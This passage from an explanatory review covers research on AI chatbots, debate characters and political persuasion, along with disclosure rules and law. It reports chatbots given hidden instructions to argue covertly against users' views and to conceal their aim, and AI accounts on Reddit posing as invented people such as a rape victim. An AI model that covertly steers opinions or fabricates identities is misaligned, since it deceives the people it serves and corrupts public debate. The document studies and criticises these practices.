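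In this mode, the chatbot always argues against her view, so she can't pick an opponent who actually agrees with her. She can still avoid the argument by staying in the question-and-answer mode.

The team checks the assistant with CivicEval, a tool in which a second model reads whole conversations and scores them against checklists. For example, the assistant should be even-handed in the question-and-answer mode, and in the other two modes it should be open about disagreeing and avoid manipulative language. The researchers admit that prompts can produce this behaviour, but often unreliably.

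Even if the chatbot behaves well, it may not improve anyone's reasoning, and the team treats that as a separate question. Its preregistered study (the researchers recorded the plan in advance) compares the three modes with alternatives that don't involve a chatbot. It assesses how well voters understand a measure and its trade-offs, how confident they are, how well they justify their position, and whether any differences last a month.

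The University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* described the study as under way and still looking for participants, and the team had published no results by early December 2026. The comparison between modes will be more informative than the comparison with no chatbot. The question-and-answer mode is the closest of the three to a default assistant, so if people justify their votes better after the argumentative or reflective mode, the way the assistant behaved probably helped. If all three modes work better than a leaflet but no better than one another, the extra information might explain the improvement.

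### A debate compared with a two-sided search page

In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a debate between characters reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Forty people, mostly students, each used two systems in a laboratory, with four topics on each, in random order. The topics included abortion, a universal basic income and whether schools should ban TikTok.

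One system was ArgumentSearch, a search engine that shows snippets from the web in two columns, for and against. In the other, GPT-4 generated characters with relevant jobs, such as an aerospace engineer and a resource economist for a debate on colonising space. Each character gave one argument of up to 200 words per round and could respond to earlier arguments. Users could edit or replace characters and start new rounds.

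An eye tracker recorded how long and how often people looked at arguments for and against their own view. The researchers turned this into a ratio. If O is the attention a person gave to opposing text, divided by the number of opposing characters, and A is the same figure for agreeing text, the ratio is

O ÷ (O + A)

so 0.5 means equal attention per character, and a higher figure means more attention to the other side.

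The latest version of the paper, from September 2025, has valid recordings for 39 people and uses 37 in the main tests. The average ratio was 0.524 with the debate and 0.545 with the search page. Shi and colleagues also scored how far people moved away from their starting side, giving more weight to changes by confident people. That score was 0.40 after the debate and 0.47 after the search page. A moderately confident person who moved one step on the five-point opinion scale would score about 3. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both slightly favoured the search page. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

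Participants may also have had little bias for the debate to reduce. Both ratios are above 0.5, so they gave opposing text slightly more attention even when they used the search page. Looking is also an imperfect measure of bias, since a person may study an opposing argument only to find fault with it.

A user can also have a high ratio while reading mostly her own side. Suppose she picks three characters who agree with her and one who doesn't, and spends 50 seconds reading each of the three and 60 seconds reading the other. Her ratio is 60 ÷ (60 + 50) = 0.545, which makes her look open-minded, but she spent only 29% of her reading time (60 of 210 seconds) on the opposing view. This is a realistic concern because participants chose on average 0.91 fewer characters who opposed their view than who shared it.

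Shi and colleagues do report one benefit, which they call a buffering effect. People who scored high on a questionnaire measuring their general tendency to confirmation bias paid less attention to opposing text, and the debate seemed to weaken this pattern. The evidence is thin, as the two tests of whether the debate made a difference to these people gave p-values of 0.085 and 0.150. The effect would be worth testing in a larger study, particularly since the people most prone to the bias are the ones such a system ought to help.

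Earlier versions of the paper were much more favourable to the debate, concluding that it reduced confirmation bias and loosened people's attachment to their beliefs. They reported that people looked significantly longer at opposing than at agreeing text in the debate, but not on the search page. That doesn't establish a difference between the two systems. In that analysis, opposing text received about 54% of the average viewing time in the debate and 52% on the search page. When the researchers reanalysed the data and compared the systems directly, the small difference favoured the search page instead.

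The earlier finding on beliefs depended on how the researchers scored changes in ratings. After the debate, 24.4% of ratings became less supportive of the proposal, such as a ban on TikTok, compared with 11.8% after the search page. This score treated an opponent of the ban who became more opposed the same as a supporter who began to doubt it. The newer score counts only movement away from a person's starting side, and on that score the systems look alike.

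The shift in ratings against proposals seems real, because the two systems still moved ratings differently in the 2025 version (p = 0.0015). Naveed and Fain's objective character had a similar effect. Perhaps any speaker who keeps raising complications makes a new policy look worse, whether there is one speaker or four.

In interviews, some participants said the debate had given them an argument they hadn't considered. One changed position on animal testing after reading about methods that need no animals. Others complained that the characters repeated themselves and never reached a solution. The characters had no sources to cite, because searching for evidence made the replies too slow for the eye-tracking experiment. The search page linked its arguments to real articles, so it differed from the debate in its sourcing as well as in its use of columns instead of characters.

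### Two advocates when the question has an answer

Opposed characters did better in an experiment on factual claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge statements about COVID-19, for example that home-made cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half the participants held mainstream views on the pandemic and half were sceptical. Experts had checked the statements against scientific papers, so each answer could be marked right or wrong.

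In the debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds, and the participant could question either one. In the other sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for an answer picked at random, which was correct about half the time. The table shows how often people were right before and after:

| Participants | Two opposed advocates | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
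| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Final accuracy was about ten percentage points higher with two advocates than with a single adviser. Most of the advantage came from people with mainstream views, and the 4.7-point gap among sceptics could be chance (p = 0.2). People changed their answers less often with the debate, which mainly stopped them from abandoning correct ones. Mainstream participants went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of single-adviser sessions.

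Confidence also matched accuracy better after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a person gave an answer and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), so lower is better. Participants scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with the single adviser. The second score is worse than the 0.25 they would have received for answering "50%" every time.

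That adviser was unusually unreliable, though. From the published table, people ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and about 37% when it argued for the falsehood. If an adviser is right with probability q, and people respond to it in the same way, their accuracy should be

0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

This exceeds the debate's 70% once q is above about 0.7. On these numbers, a single adviser who was right four times out of five would help people more than a debate in which one side is always wrong. A good current chatbot would probably exceed that threshold on factual questions if it were allowed to answer honestly. The debate is valuable when users can't tell whether their adviser is honest, or when someone has slanted the adviser's answers.

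The result is hard to apply to contested questions. In this experiment one advocate always defended a falsehood, and the hope behind AI debate is that falsehoods are easier to expose than to maintain. In a dispute over whether drivers should pay to enter downtown, neither side is necessarily defending a falsehood. Two people can agree on every fact about the charge and still disagree about whether cleaner air is worth the cost to night-shift cleaners. A debate can lay out that choice, but researchers can't score whether it led people to the correct one.

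Most contested questions contain some factual claims, such as how much traffic fell in other cities, and characters arguing opposite sides could plausibly help users assess them. A system would need to separate these claims from value judgements, or users may treat settled facts as matters of taste. Shi and colleagues warn, for example, that a debate on whether the Earth is flat would give the idea more standing than it deserves.

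### Preparing for a public meeting

*EJAI* and *AI-Voyager* both compared characters with an ordinary assistant, which is a fairer test of what the characters add.

In Pačes-Wiles and colleagues' study, 15 people acted as residents preparing for a town hall meeting. They spent eight minutes with each of three systems: a map with documents, the same material with a single chatbot, and the full system with its two characters. The researchers then sorted what participants did and said into categories, using a model for the first pass:

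| Number of times participants... | Map and documents | Single chatbot | Two characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked a claim | 5 | 12 | 21 |
| Relied on a claim without checking | 6 | 13 | 5 |
| Discussed trade-offs | 11 | 11 | 8 |

The rise in checking is encouraging, given how rarely people look at sources elsewhere. One participant doubted a claim by the Corporate Executive because it came from Google. But the full system also told users which data were missing, and that reminder could have prompted the checking even without the characters. The figures for trade-offs are more disappointing, because the characters are meant to help people weigh costs against benefits. Participants also drew less on local testimony when the characters were on screen. All of these counts are only rough indications because the study had 15 participants.

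In Gaikwad and colleagues' study, 24 people aged 18 to 24 explored one AI bill with only the general mode and another with both the general mode and the five viewpoints. The model, documents and citations were the same in both. Most participants preferred having the viewpoints, which brought up issues faster than they could have found them alone. Some saw a drawback in that. One said that working without them "allowed me as a human to think a little bit more", and another worried that ready-made perspectives put issues into "buckets".

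These comments suggest that a set of viewpoints can have the same fault as a single polished answer. If the Philosopher has already raised fairness and the Policymaker has raised enforcement, the user still has to weigh these considerations, but she may not ask what is missing because the list seems finished. The study recorded what people preferred and how they described their thinking, but did not score their reasoning.

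### Agora and the empty chair

Some researchers use characters to represent people who aren't present. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) based the characters in *Agora* on recorded interviews with 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about hiring local or foreign workers. A user drafts a policy, and a model predicts from each interview how strongly that person would support it. Clicking on a face plays 60 to 90 seconds of the person's own voice, which the model has edited together to explain the predicted view. The user can then revise the policy and see whose predicted support changes.

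In the experiment, 44 students competed for a $50 bonus by trying to write policies with as much predicted support as possible. Half could hear the voices and read summaries, and the others saw only how support was distributed. Students with the full version reported developing their problem-solving more and weighing the alternatives more. A model also judged their policies clearer, more specific and more open about uncertainty, while the other group tended to write vague statements that few people would object to.

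Fulay and colleagues did not measure whether anyone got better at finding agreement, and they say the self-reports may partly reflect enjoyment. They are developing tests of skill and having people check the model's grades. The second group got no reasons at all, so a plain list of the interviewees' reasons might have worked as well as their voices. The bonus also depended on a model's predictions of support, so a student could win it with a proposal that the interviewees would not actually support. The predictions matched the interviewees' stated positions 82% of the time, but that figure covers the two original proposals, not the new ones the students wrote.

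In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried invented characters in a real discussion. Nineteen students met for three days to recommend ways to make their campus more sustainable. Nearly all had volunteered because they already cared about the subject. During one session, a tool transcribed the small-group discussions and proposed three characters whose views were missing, often a local shopkeeper or a university maintenance worker. Each character had a life story, objections to what the students had said, and a question for a panel of experts.

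The students gave the tool an average of 6.16, apparently out of 7, for starting discussion of missing perspectives. Most of the questions it suggested were too general to be chosen, but two groups took up questions closely resembling the characters' own, about the cost to small businesses. One student said that a shopkeeper called Tony cared about the climate but couldn't afford to act on it.

Students rated their own empathy towards people who disagreed with them 0.68 points higher in a survey after the session than in one before the assembly. Fulay and Roy don't attribute the increase to the tool, because the students had spent the day in other discussions and there was no comparison group. They also never asked any shopkeepers or maintenance staff whether the characters had represented them fairly, so the students' understanding of their neighbours may have been sympathetic but mistaken.

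### Caricature

Invented characters can reduce a group to its best-known opinion. One participant in the data-centre study called the two characters "stock character[s]", and another felt that the characters had reached their conclusions before looking at the information. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues' own tests support the complaint, at least for one character. In separate tests of 27 questions, the Corporate Executive answered 23 and tended to leave out evidence against its priorities, while the Environmental Advocate and the assistant without a character answered all 27. The executive also made 14 of the 20 unsupported claims in these tests, including one that data centres cool their machines with "recycled water".

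When the two characters talked to each other, they covered most of what the executive had left out. Together they answered 26 or all 27 of the questions, depending on who spoke first. A one-sided character therefore does less harm if an opponent is sure to answer it, which is a reason to prefer debates to characters that users consult one at a time. But an exchange can also make a company and the people living next to its data centre seem like equals, when the company has far more power.

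Designers can also tell users what a character is. Gaikwad and colleagues describe their viewpoints as ways of analysing a text and don't claim that these represent any community. This is honest, but the label doesn't bring the Civilian's answer any closer to what civilians would say, and the researchers did not test whether users kept the label in mind.

Agora is easier to defend, because its voices belong to real people who said those words. But a model still selects the clips and predicts how each person would react to a policy they never discussed. One student at the campus assembly feared that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices" and suggested dropping the people and listing missing points instead. Other students valued the life stories because they made an abstract cost feel like somebody's problem. An experiment could settle fairly easily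 whether the people add anything, by giving half the groups Tony and the other half only his arguments.

### One model and a chosen cast

A single model usually writes every part, and users can forget this. One participant in the data-centre study took agreement between the two characters as a sign that a claim was true. Agreement between two independent experts is some evidence, but here the same model played both characters and used the same documents. The characters may also differ too little. Their interpretations were not meaningfully different in one of the 12 exchanges where the advocate spoke first, and in three of the 12 where the executive did.

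The COVID-19 experiment offers a partial answer, since one model argued both sides and people still benefited. A model can evidently produce two opposed cases when instructed to. It may still argue one of them better, as GPT-4o did on feminism, or leave out other views entirely. Using a different model for each character might help, though models trained on similar text will probably share many of the same gaps.

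Someone also has to choose the characters, and that choice affects the discussion. For the downtown charge, a shopkeeper and a cyclist would produce a quite different discussion from a night-shift cleaner and an asthmatic child's mother. The data-centre system had two characters, and one participant asked for a third, an ordinary resident with no fixed position. Its documents were also uneven, with 77 corporate reports and disclosures but only 44 comments from the public. Publishing the instructions, as Gaikwad and colleagues do, lets outsiders object to such choices, though letting users add characters is a more direct remedy.

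Users who choose the characters may pick the ones they like. Shi and colleagues' participants leaned that way on average, although some did the opposite, and one kept generating characters until an opponent appeared. In *AI-Voyager*, one person picked the Civilian "because I am a civilian", another picked it for its simple language, and a third picked the AI Developer because its view would be very different from their own. So people don't choose only by agreement, but the researchers had asked them to try several viewpoints, and users at home won't be given that instruction.

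Shi and colleagues suggest labelling each character's stance so that users notice when their selection is lopsided, but the labels would also make opposing characters easier to avoid. It would be safer to show an opposing character by default and let the user remove it. Even a user who removed it immediately would know that there was another side.

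## Long use, hidden characters and disclosure

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to discuss a set topic with a chatbot for a few minutes. In ordinary life, people choose their own topics, may use the same chatbot every day for months, and rarely see its instructions. These differences could weaken or strengthen a slanted character's influence. For example, few users will ever ask Ray about the downtown charge, but those who do may have been talking to him for a year.

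A short experiment measures the effect of a conversation only after it has started. If talking with Ray about a contested question moves a user's opinion by five points, and one in ten of his users ever has that conversation, the average shift across all his users is half a point. To estimate a character's influence in daily life, researchers therefore also need to know how often the subject comes up.

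### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and had people use it for about three months. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. The chatbot worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to it.

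The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version that covertly argued against their view of a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. Another 1,106 used the ordinary version. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. Participants in all groups earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

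Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the topic to give the covert version a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it comes up naturally when people talk about jobs, money or AI.

For the covert version, the researchers added a paragraph to the system prompt under the heading "Private confidential goals". It made the chatbot an opponent of basic income if the participant supported it, and a proponent if the participant opposed it. When a conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty, and only then, the chatbot was to mention basic income in passing and add a sentence or two for its side, at most once per conversation. A second model checked these mentions, and the software dropped any closing paragraph in which the mention looked forced.

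The table shows how far opinions moved towards the chatbot's side, with 95% intervals where the researchers give them:

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Index of three questions, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same index, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

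For the last row, the researchers counted anyone who supported the payment as a "yes" voter and everyone else as a "no". On that measure, the covert effect could be zero or nearly four points. On the index, the effect was just large enough to detect with a one-sided test the researchers had planned in advance.

The effect was small partly because the chatbot seldom had occasion to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen a mention of it. The researchers then put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never saw a mention, and only 44% had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side.

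Rarity does not explain everything, though. Among people who answered the final survey, the covert instruction raised the share who had met such an argument by 51 percentage points. If it affected nobody else, the effect on those who met the argument was

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings also met 2.4 times as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no further.

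The arguments were also very short. The sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits the evidence from the UK experiments that people respond to a large amount of relevant argument.

An earlier test on the same platform suggests that hiding the chatbot's aim was not the main obstacle, since a hidden stance can persuade people who actually discuss the subject. In July the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to stress the benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 after three weeks and no longer detectable after nine.

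The 1-point and 21-point effects are also harder to compare than they look because the researchers measured them after different delays. They asked about basic income immediately after the open conversation, but days or weeks after many participants had last seen a covert mention. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for a covert mention within 24 hours of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. Those people were not a random selection, so the difference is only suggestive.

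Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. Nobody knows how much of the 21 points would have lasted. In the UK experiments about 40% of the effect remained after a month, and in Kim and colleagues' study nearly all the differences had disappeared by then. The open conversation would probably still have had the larger effect, but less than twenty times as large.

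On five-point scales, people in the covert group rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and were 0.14 points less inclined to keep using it. Their trust in it and the number of messages they sent did not detectably change. Velez and colleagues infer that a company would lose users if its chatbot tried harder to persuade them. That is plausible, but the experiment tested only one very restrained instruction, and a person with years of saved chats may tolerate more than someone trying out a university's chatbot.

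### Companions and other gaps

The covert chatbot had a stance but no life story and almost nothing else that makes up a character. People used it for tasks such as planning trips. Someone who talks to a companion every evening may tell it about her job, her family and her fears, which would give it far more chances to bring up its stance than a request for a recipe. She may also care what it thinks of her. If Ray were her closest confidant, disagreeing with him about the downtown charge might feel like disappointing a friend.

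Velez and colleagues' data offer only very weak evidence about this. The covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 among those who hadn't, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Trusting a search tool after four weeks is also quite different from being attached to a companion. The experiment is good evidence about a general assistant that drops an occasional hint, but it isn't grounds for reassurance about companions.

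Testing companion chatbots would be difficult because researchers cannot randomly assign people to become attached to one. They could recruit existing users and, with their consent, randomly vary whether the chatbot takes a side on an issue. Even that would raise ethical problems if participants were lonely or very young.

The experiment also covered only one issue. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarized questions, where people hold firmer views. But a developer could tilt a character's answers on every political subject, as xAI's instructions sometimes did with Grok, and the effects might add up. Training a model to persuade, or steering it towards slanted sources, might also be more persuasive than a paragraph in a prompt.

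Users also raise politics themselves, so the chatbot doesn't have to introduce it. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, in which about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have about 30 a year that touch on such subjects. The true number must vary enormously, since some people never discuss politics and others do so constantly. Those who discuss it constantly probably also have the most settled opinions.

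### Invented lives on Reddit

Velez and colleagues' participants had agreed to take part and knew that they might see persuasive material, but the members of r/ChangeMyView had no such warning. On this Reddit forum, which has almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to reply to 1,061 posts without disclosing that a model had written the comments. Their draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the system, assigned to posts at random. In the generic version, the models saw only the post. In the personalized version, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's history.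 The third version used a model trained on comments that had won deltas, which users award to replies that change their view. For each post, the software generated 16 replies and a model picked the best through a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed each comment for harmful content.

Some of the accounts claimed personal experience by posing as invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specializing in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

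The researchers reported that the generic comments won deltas 17% of the time, the personalized ones 18%, those from the model trained on successful comments 9%, and those by human commenters 3%. The researchers ranked the personalized version in the 99th percentile of the forum's users. They also noted that no member had ever said they suspected an AI was writing the comments.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after collecting the data. They admitted breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. They had falsely told the model that the users had consented, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University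 of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab worried that people may stop debating on the forum if they suspect that their opponents are bots.

The university formally warned the lead researcher but initially told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit then prepared formal legal demands, and within days the university told 404 Media that the researchers would not publish the results. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* quotes the university as saying that the researchers had decided this "of their own accord" and reports that its ethics committee would review such projects more strictly. According to Swissinfo, the committee had considered the plan in April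 2024 as one of four proposed studies, and it was the only one that used AI bots.

Ethics aside, the numbers deserve little weight. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters. People on the forum choose which posts to answer and often reply in a hurry, whereas the software posted the best of 16 attempts. The researchers also excluded every post that was later deleted, 583 of the 1,061. If people who had changed their minds were more likely to leave their posts up, this would have inflated the success rates. A delta is a public acknowledgement, often for a single good point, so it gives less information than ratings from before and after a conversation.

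The experiment also can't show whether the invented identities helped. Its three versions differed in what the models knew about the author and in how they wrote, but it never compared the same comment with and without a claimed identity. The 17% and 18% results suggest that personalization added little, which agrees with the UK experiments, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate benefit.

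However, a user who picks Ray from a menu knows that he has never driven a bus, but readers of the forum had every reason to think that the rape survivor was real. If someone says that a policy would have made her ordeal worse, her testimony is evidence that readers should take into account. By inventing the survivor, the model fabricated evidence as well as hiding that it was a machine.

### Disclosing the purpose

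The obvious remedy for a hidden character is to tell people about it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested two ways to do this in July 2026, in the experiment where a label identifying the chatbot as an AI made almost no difference. The 1,500 participants each discussed one of 60 UK policy issues with a chatbot for two to six turns, in a conversation the researchers presented as outreach from a campaign. The chatbot always argued for the policy with facts and evidence, and had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

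One group saw only the AI label, on a card before the chat and in a banner during it. Another saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would take, its method and the order to conceal its aim. The average shifts towards the policy, out of 100 points, were:

| What participants saw | Shift |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

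Disclosing the purpose reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (interval 4.4 to 9.3) compared with the label alone, after adjustment for the issue and other factors.

At least 98% of participants in every group correctly said afterwards that they had talked with an AI, so they learned little from the label. Nearly 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. Readers on Reddit, by contrast, would have learned something new from the same label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their results don't apply to AI-written posts in a feed.

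Compared with the group with no label, people who knew the chatbot's purpose said they argued back more in their heads, rated the conversation as more manipulative, and viewed the campaign's methods less favourably. But they didn't leave early, and they sent slightly more messages.

The estimated reduction appeared on all 60 issues, but this is weak evidence that the effect was consistent across them. Each group had only about eight people per issue, so the statistical model pulled every estimate towards the overall average. Some of the overall reduction may also come from embarrassment, since people who have just read that a chatbot will try to change their minds may be reluctant to report that it succeeded.

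Other evidence shows that knowing about persuasion does not make people immune to it. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people recognised that the open conversation was an attempt to persuade them and still moved by 21 points. In Fisher and colleagues' study, those who noticed a slant shifted as much as those who missed it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure may have worked better because people read it before the conversation and could be on guard from the start. It was also unusually specific, and "This chatbot has instructions to argue for a rent freeze and to hide that aim" is more useful to a reader than a vague sense of bias.

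The researchers disclosed the purpose, method and concealment together, so they can't tell which of these mattered. If people reacted mostly to the concealment, a note saying that a character like Ray openly opposes the downtown charge might hardly reduce his influence. Users may also stop reading such notes after seeing a few dozen.

### Warnings that blunt accurate information

A disclosure that makes people resist a chatbot will do so whether the chatbot is right or wrong. DiGiuseppe and Robison show the harm this can do. Their 2,144 American participants each held one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to be persuasive but truthful, then argued for the economists' view over three exchanges.

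Before the chat, a quarter of participants saw no warning. A second group read a general caution that AI systems may have biases and are not definitive sources on contested issues. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party, so Republicans read about liberal sources and Democrats about conservative ones. One of these two groups also read about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

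With no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger partisan warning it fell by 0.86, a reduction in the effect of

(1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 ≈ 28%

with an interval from 16% to 40%. The milder partisan warning cut the effect by 23%. Of those who had strongly believed the misconception, 34% completely reversed their view with no warning and 22% did so after the stronger one. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general caution did, so the mention of the other party seems to have mattered more than the mention of bias.

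Every statement about Altman and every photograph was accurate. He had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden and $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. The researchers could therefore make the same chatbot look hostile to either party by choosing which facts to mention. Politicians and rival companies can do the same, and they have an incentive to whenever a chatbot contradicts them.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot was instructed to argue for the economists' view, not for either party, but their warnings did not describe this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure quoted their chatbot's instructions, which makes it a fairer warning. It could still have led people to reject good arguments, since the researchers did not rule this out by testing whether people discounted weak claims more than strong ones.

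It would be valuable to test whether disclosure helps people reason or only makes them stubborn. Researchers could have one chatbot argue from accurate claims and another from false ones, and show the disclosure to half of each group. If the disclosure reduced the influence of the false claims more, it would be helping people reason. If it reduced the influence of both equally, it would only be making them stubborn, which is sometimes useful protection.

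### What the law covers

As of December 2026, the main chatbot laws in the European Union, California and China all require some form of disclosure that a chatbot is an AI. They differ on manipulation, and none requires an operator to tell users which side a character is instructed to take.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Judging by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants, it usually is obvious in an ordinary chat window.

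Article 5 of the same act, which has applied since February 2025, comes closer to dealing with slant. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A companion that lied to a sick user to talk her out of treatment could well meet all three conditions. A character that quietly favoured one side on the downtown charge probably would not, because a change of opinion is not necessarily a decision and the harm would be very hard to prove.

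The EU also has a regulation on political advertising that requires adverts to name their sponsors and explain how they use any personal data for targeting. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest it as a model for disclosing a chatbot's purpose, but it doesn't currently apply to chatbots.

California's 2025 companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have procedures to prevent content about suicide and self-harm (Just Security, *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, 2026). If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and protect them from sexually explicit material. None of these duties concerns a character's opinions. Laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect on 1 January 2027 will restrict some manipulative tactics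 aimed at minors, such as messages that simulate abandonment, but these laws, too, concern attachment rather than political slant.

China's rules go furthest. In April, the Cyberspace Administration of China (2026) and four other agencies issued interim measures on human-like AI services that took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and communication style and offer continuing emotional interaction. Tools for customer service, question answering, work and study are exempt unless they involve such interaction.

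Providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. They must not flatter users so much that it causes emotional dependence and damages their real relationships, or psychologically manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful interests. The rule on flattery covers adults as well as children. It is the only provision in these three laws aimed directly at anything like sycophancy, though a chatbot that merely agreed with each user's politics would probably not break it.

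The Chinese measures do control a character's stance, but in a way that would worry anyone who wants people to hear several sides. They ban content that endangers national security, promotes "historical nihilism" (an official term for accounts of the past that challenge the Communist Party's own) or goes against "core socialist values", and they require training data to fit those values. A Chinese user will learn that her companion is an AI, but the law limits which opinions the companion can express on some contested questions.

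The measures have already led companies to remove many characters. Two of China's largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down their user-made characters around the day the rules took effect, and Tencent's Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier, according to Just Security. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million, though only some of them used the characters. Some people mourned companions they had modelled on dead relatives. The rules don't ban such characters for adults, so the companies seem to have decided that shutting them down was easier than working out what "continuing emotional interaction" means. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, sent its users to a separate companion app.

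| Law | Disclosure that it is an AI | Manipulation | A character's political slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required unless obvious | Banned if it distorts decisions and is likely to cause significant harm | Covered only if it meets the conditions for manipulation |
| California's SB 243 | Required if a reasonable person could be misled | No general ban | Not covered |
| China's interim measures | Required | Banned if it leads to unreasonable decisions that harm the user's interests | Must stay within official limits |

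Some developers' own rules against steering users go further than European or Californian law, but they are voluntary. A legal duty to disclose a character's stance would be more dependable, but only if somebody checked the disclosures, since an operator willing to hide a slant may also be willing to lie about it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

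Velez and colleagues are fairly optimistic about audits. A covert slant has to appear in the chatbot's replies, so outsiders could send the chatbot the same questions at regular intervals and look for changes. This should work for a character that gives everyone the same slant. But their own covert chatbot argued for basic income when talking to opponents and against it when talking to supporters, so an auditor who averaged its replies across many users might have found them roughly balanced. To catch that kind of character, auditors would need test accounts with long histories and known opinions, and would have to compare the chatbot's replies to each.
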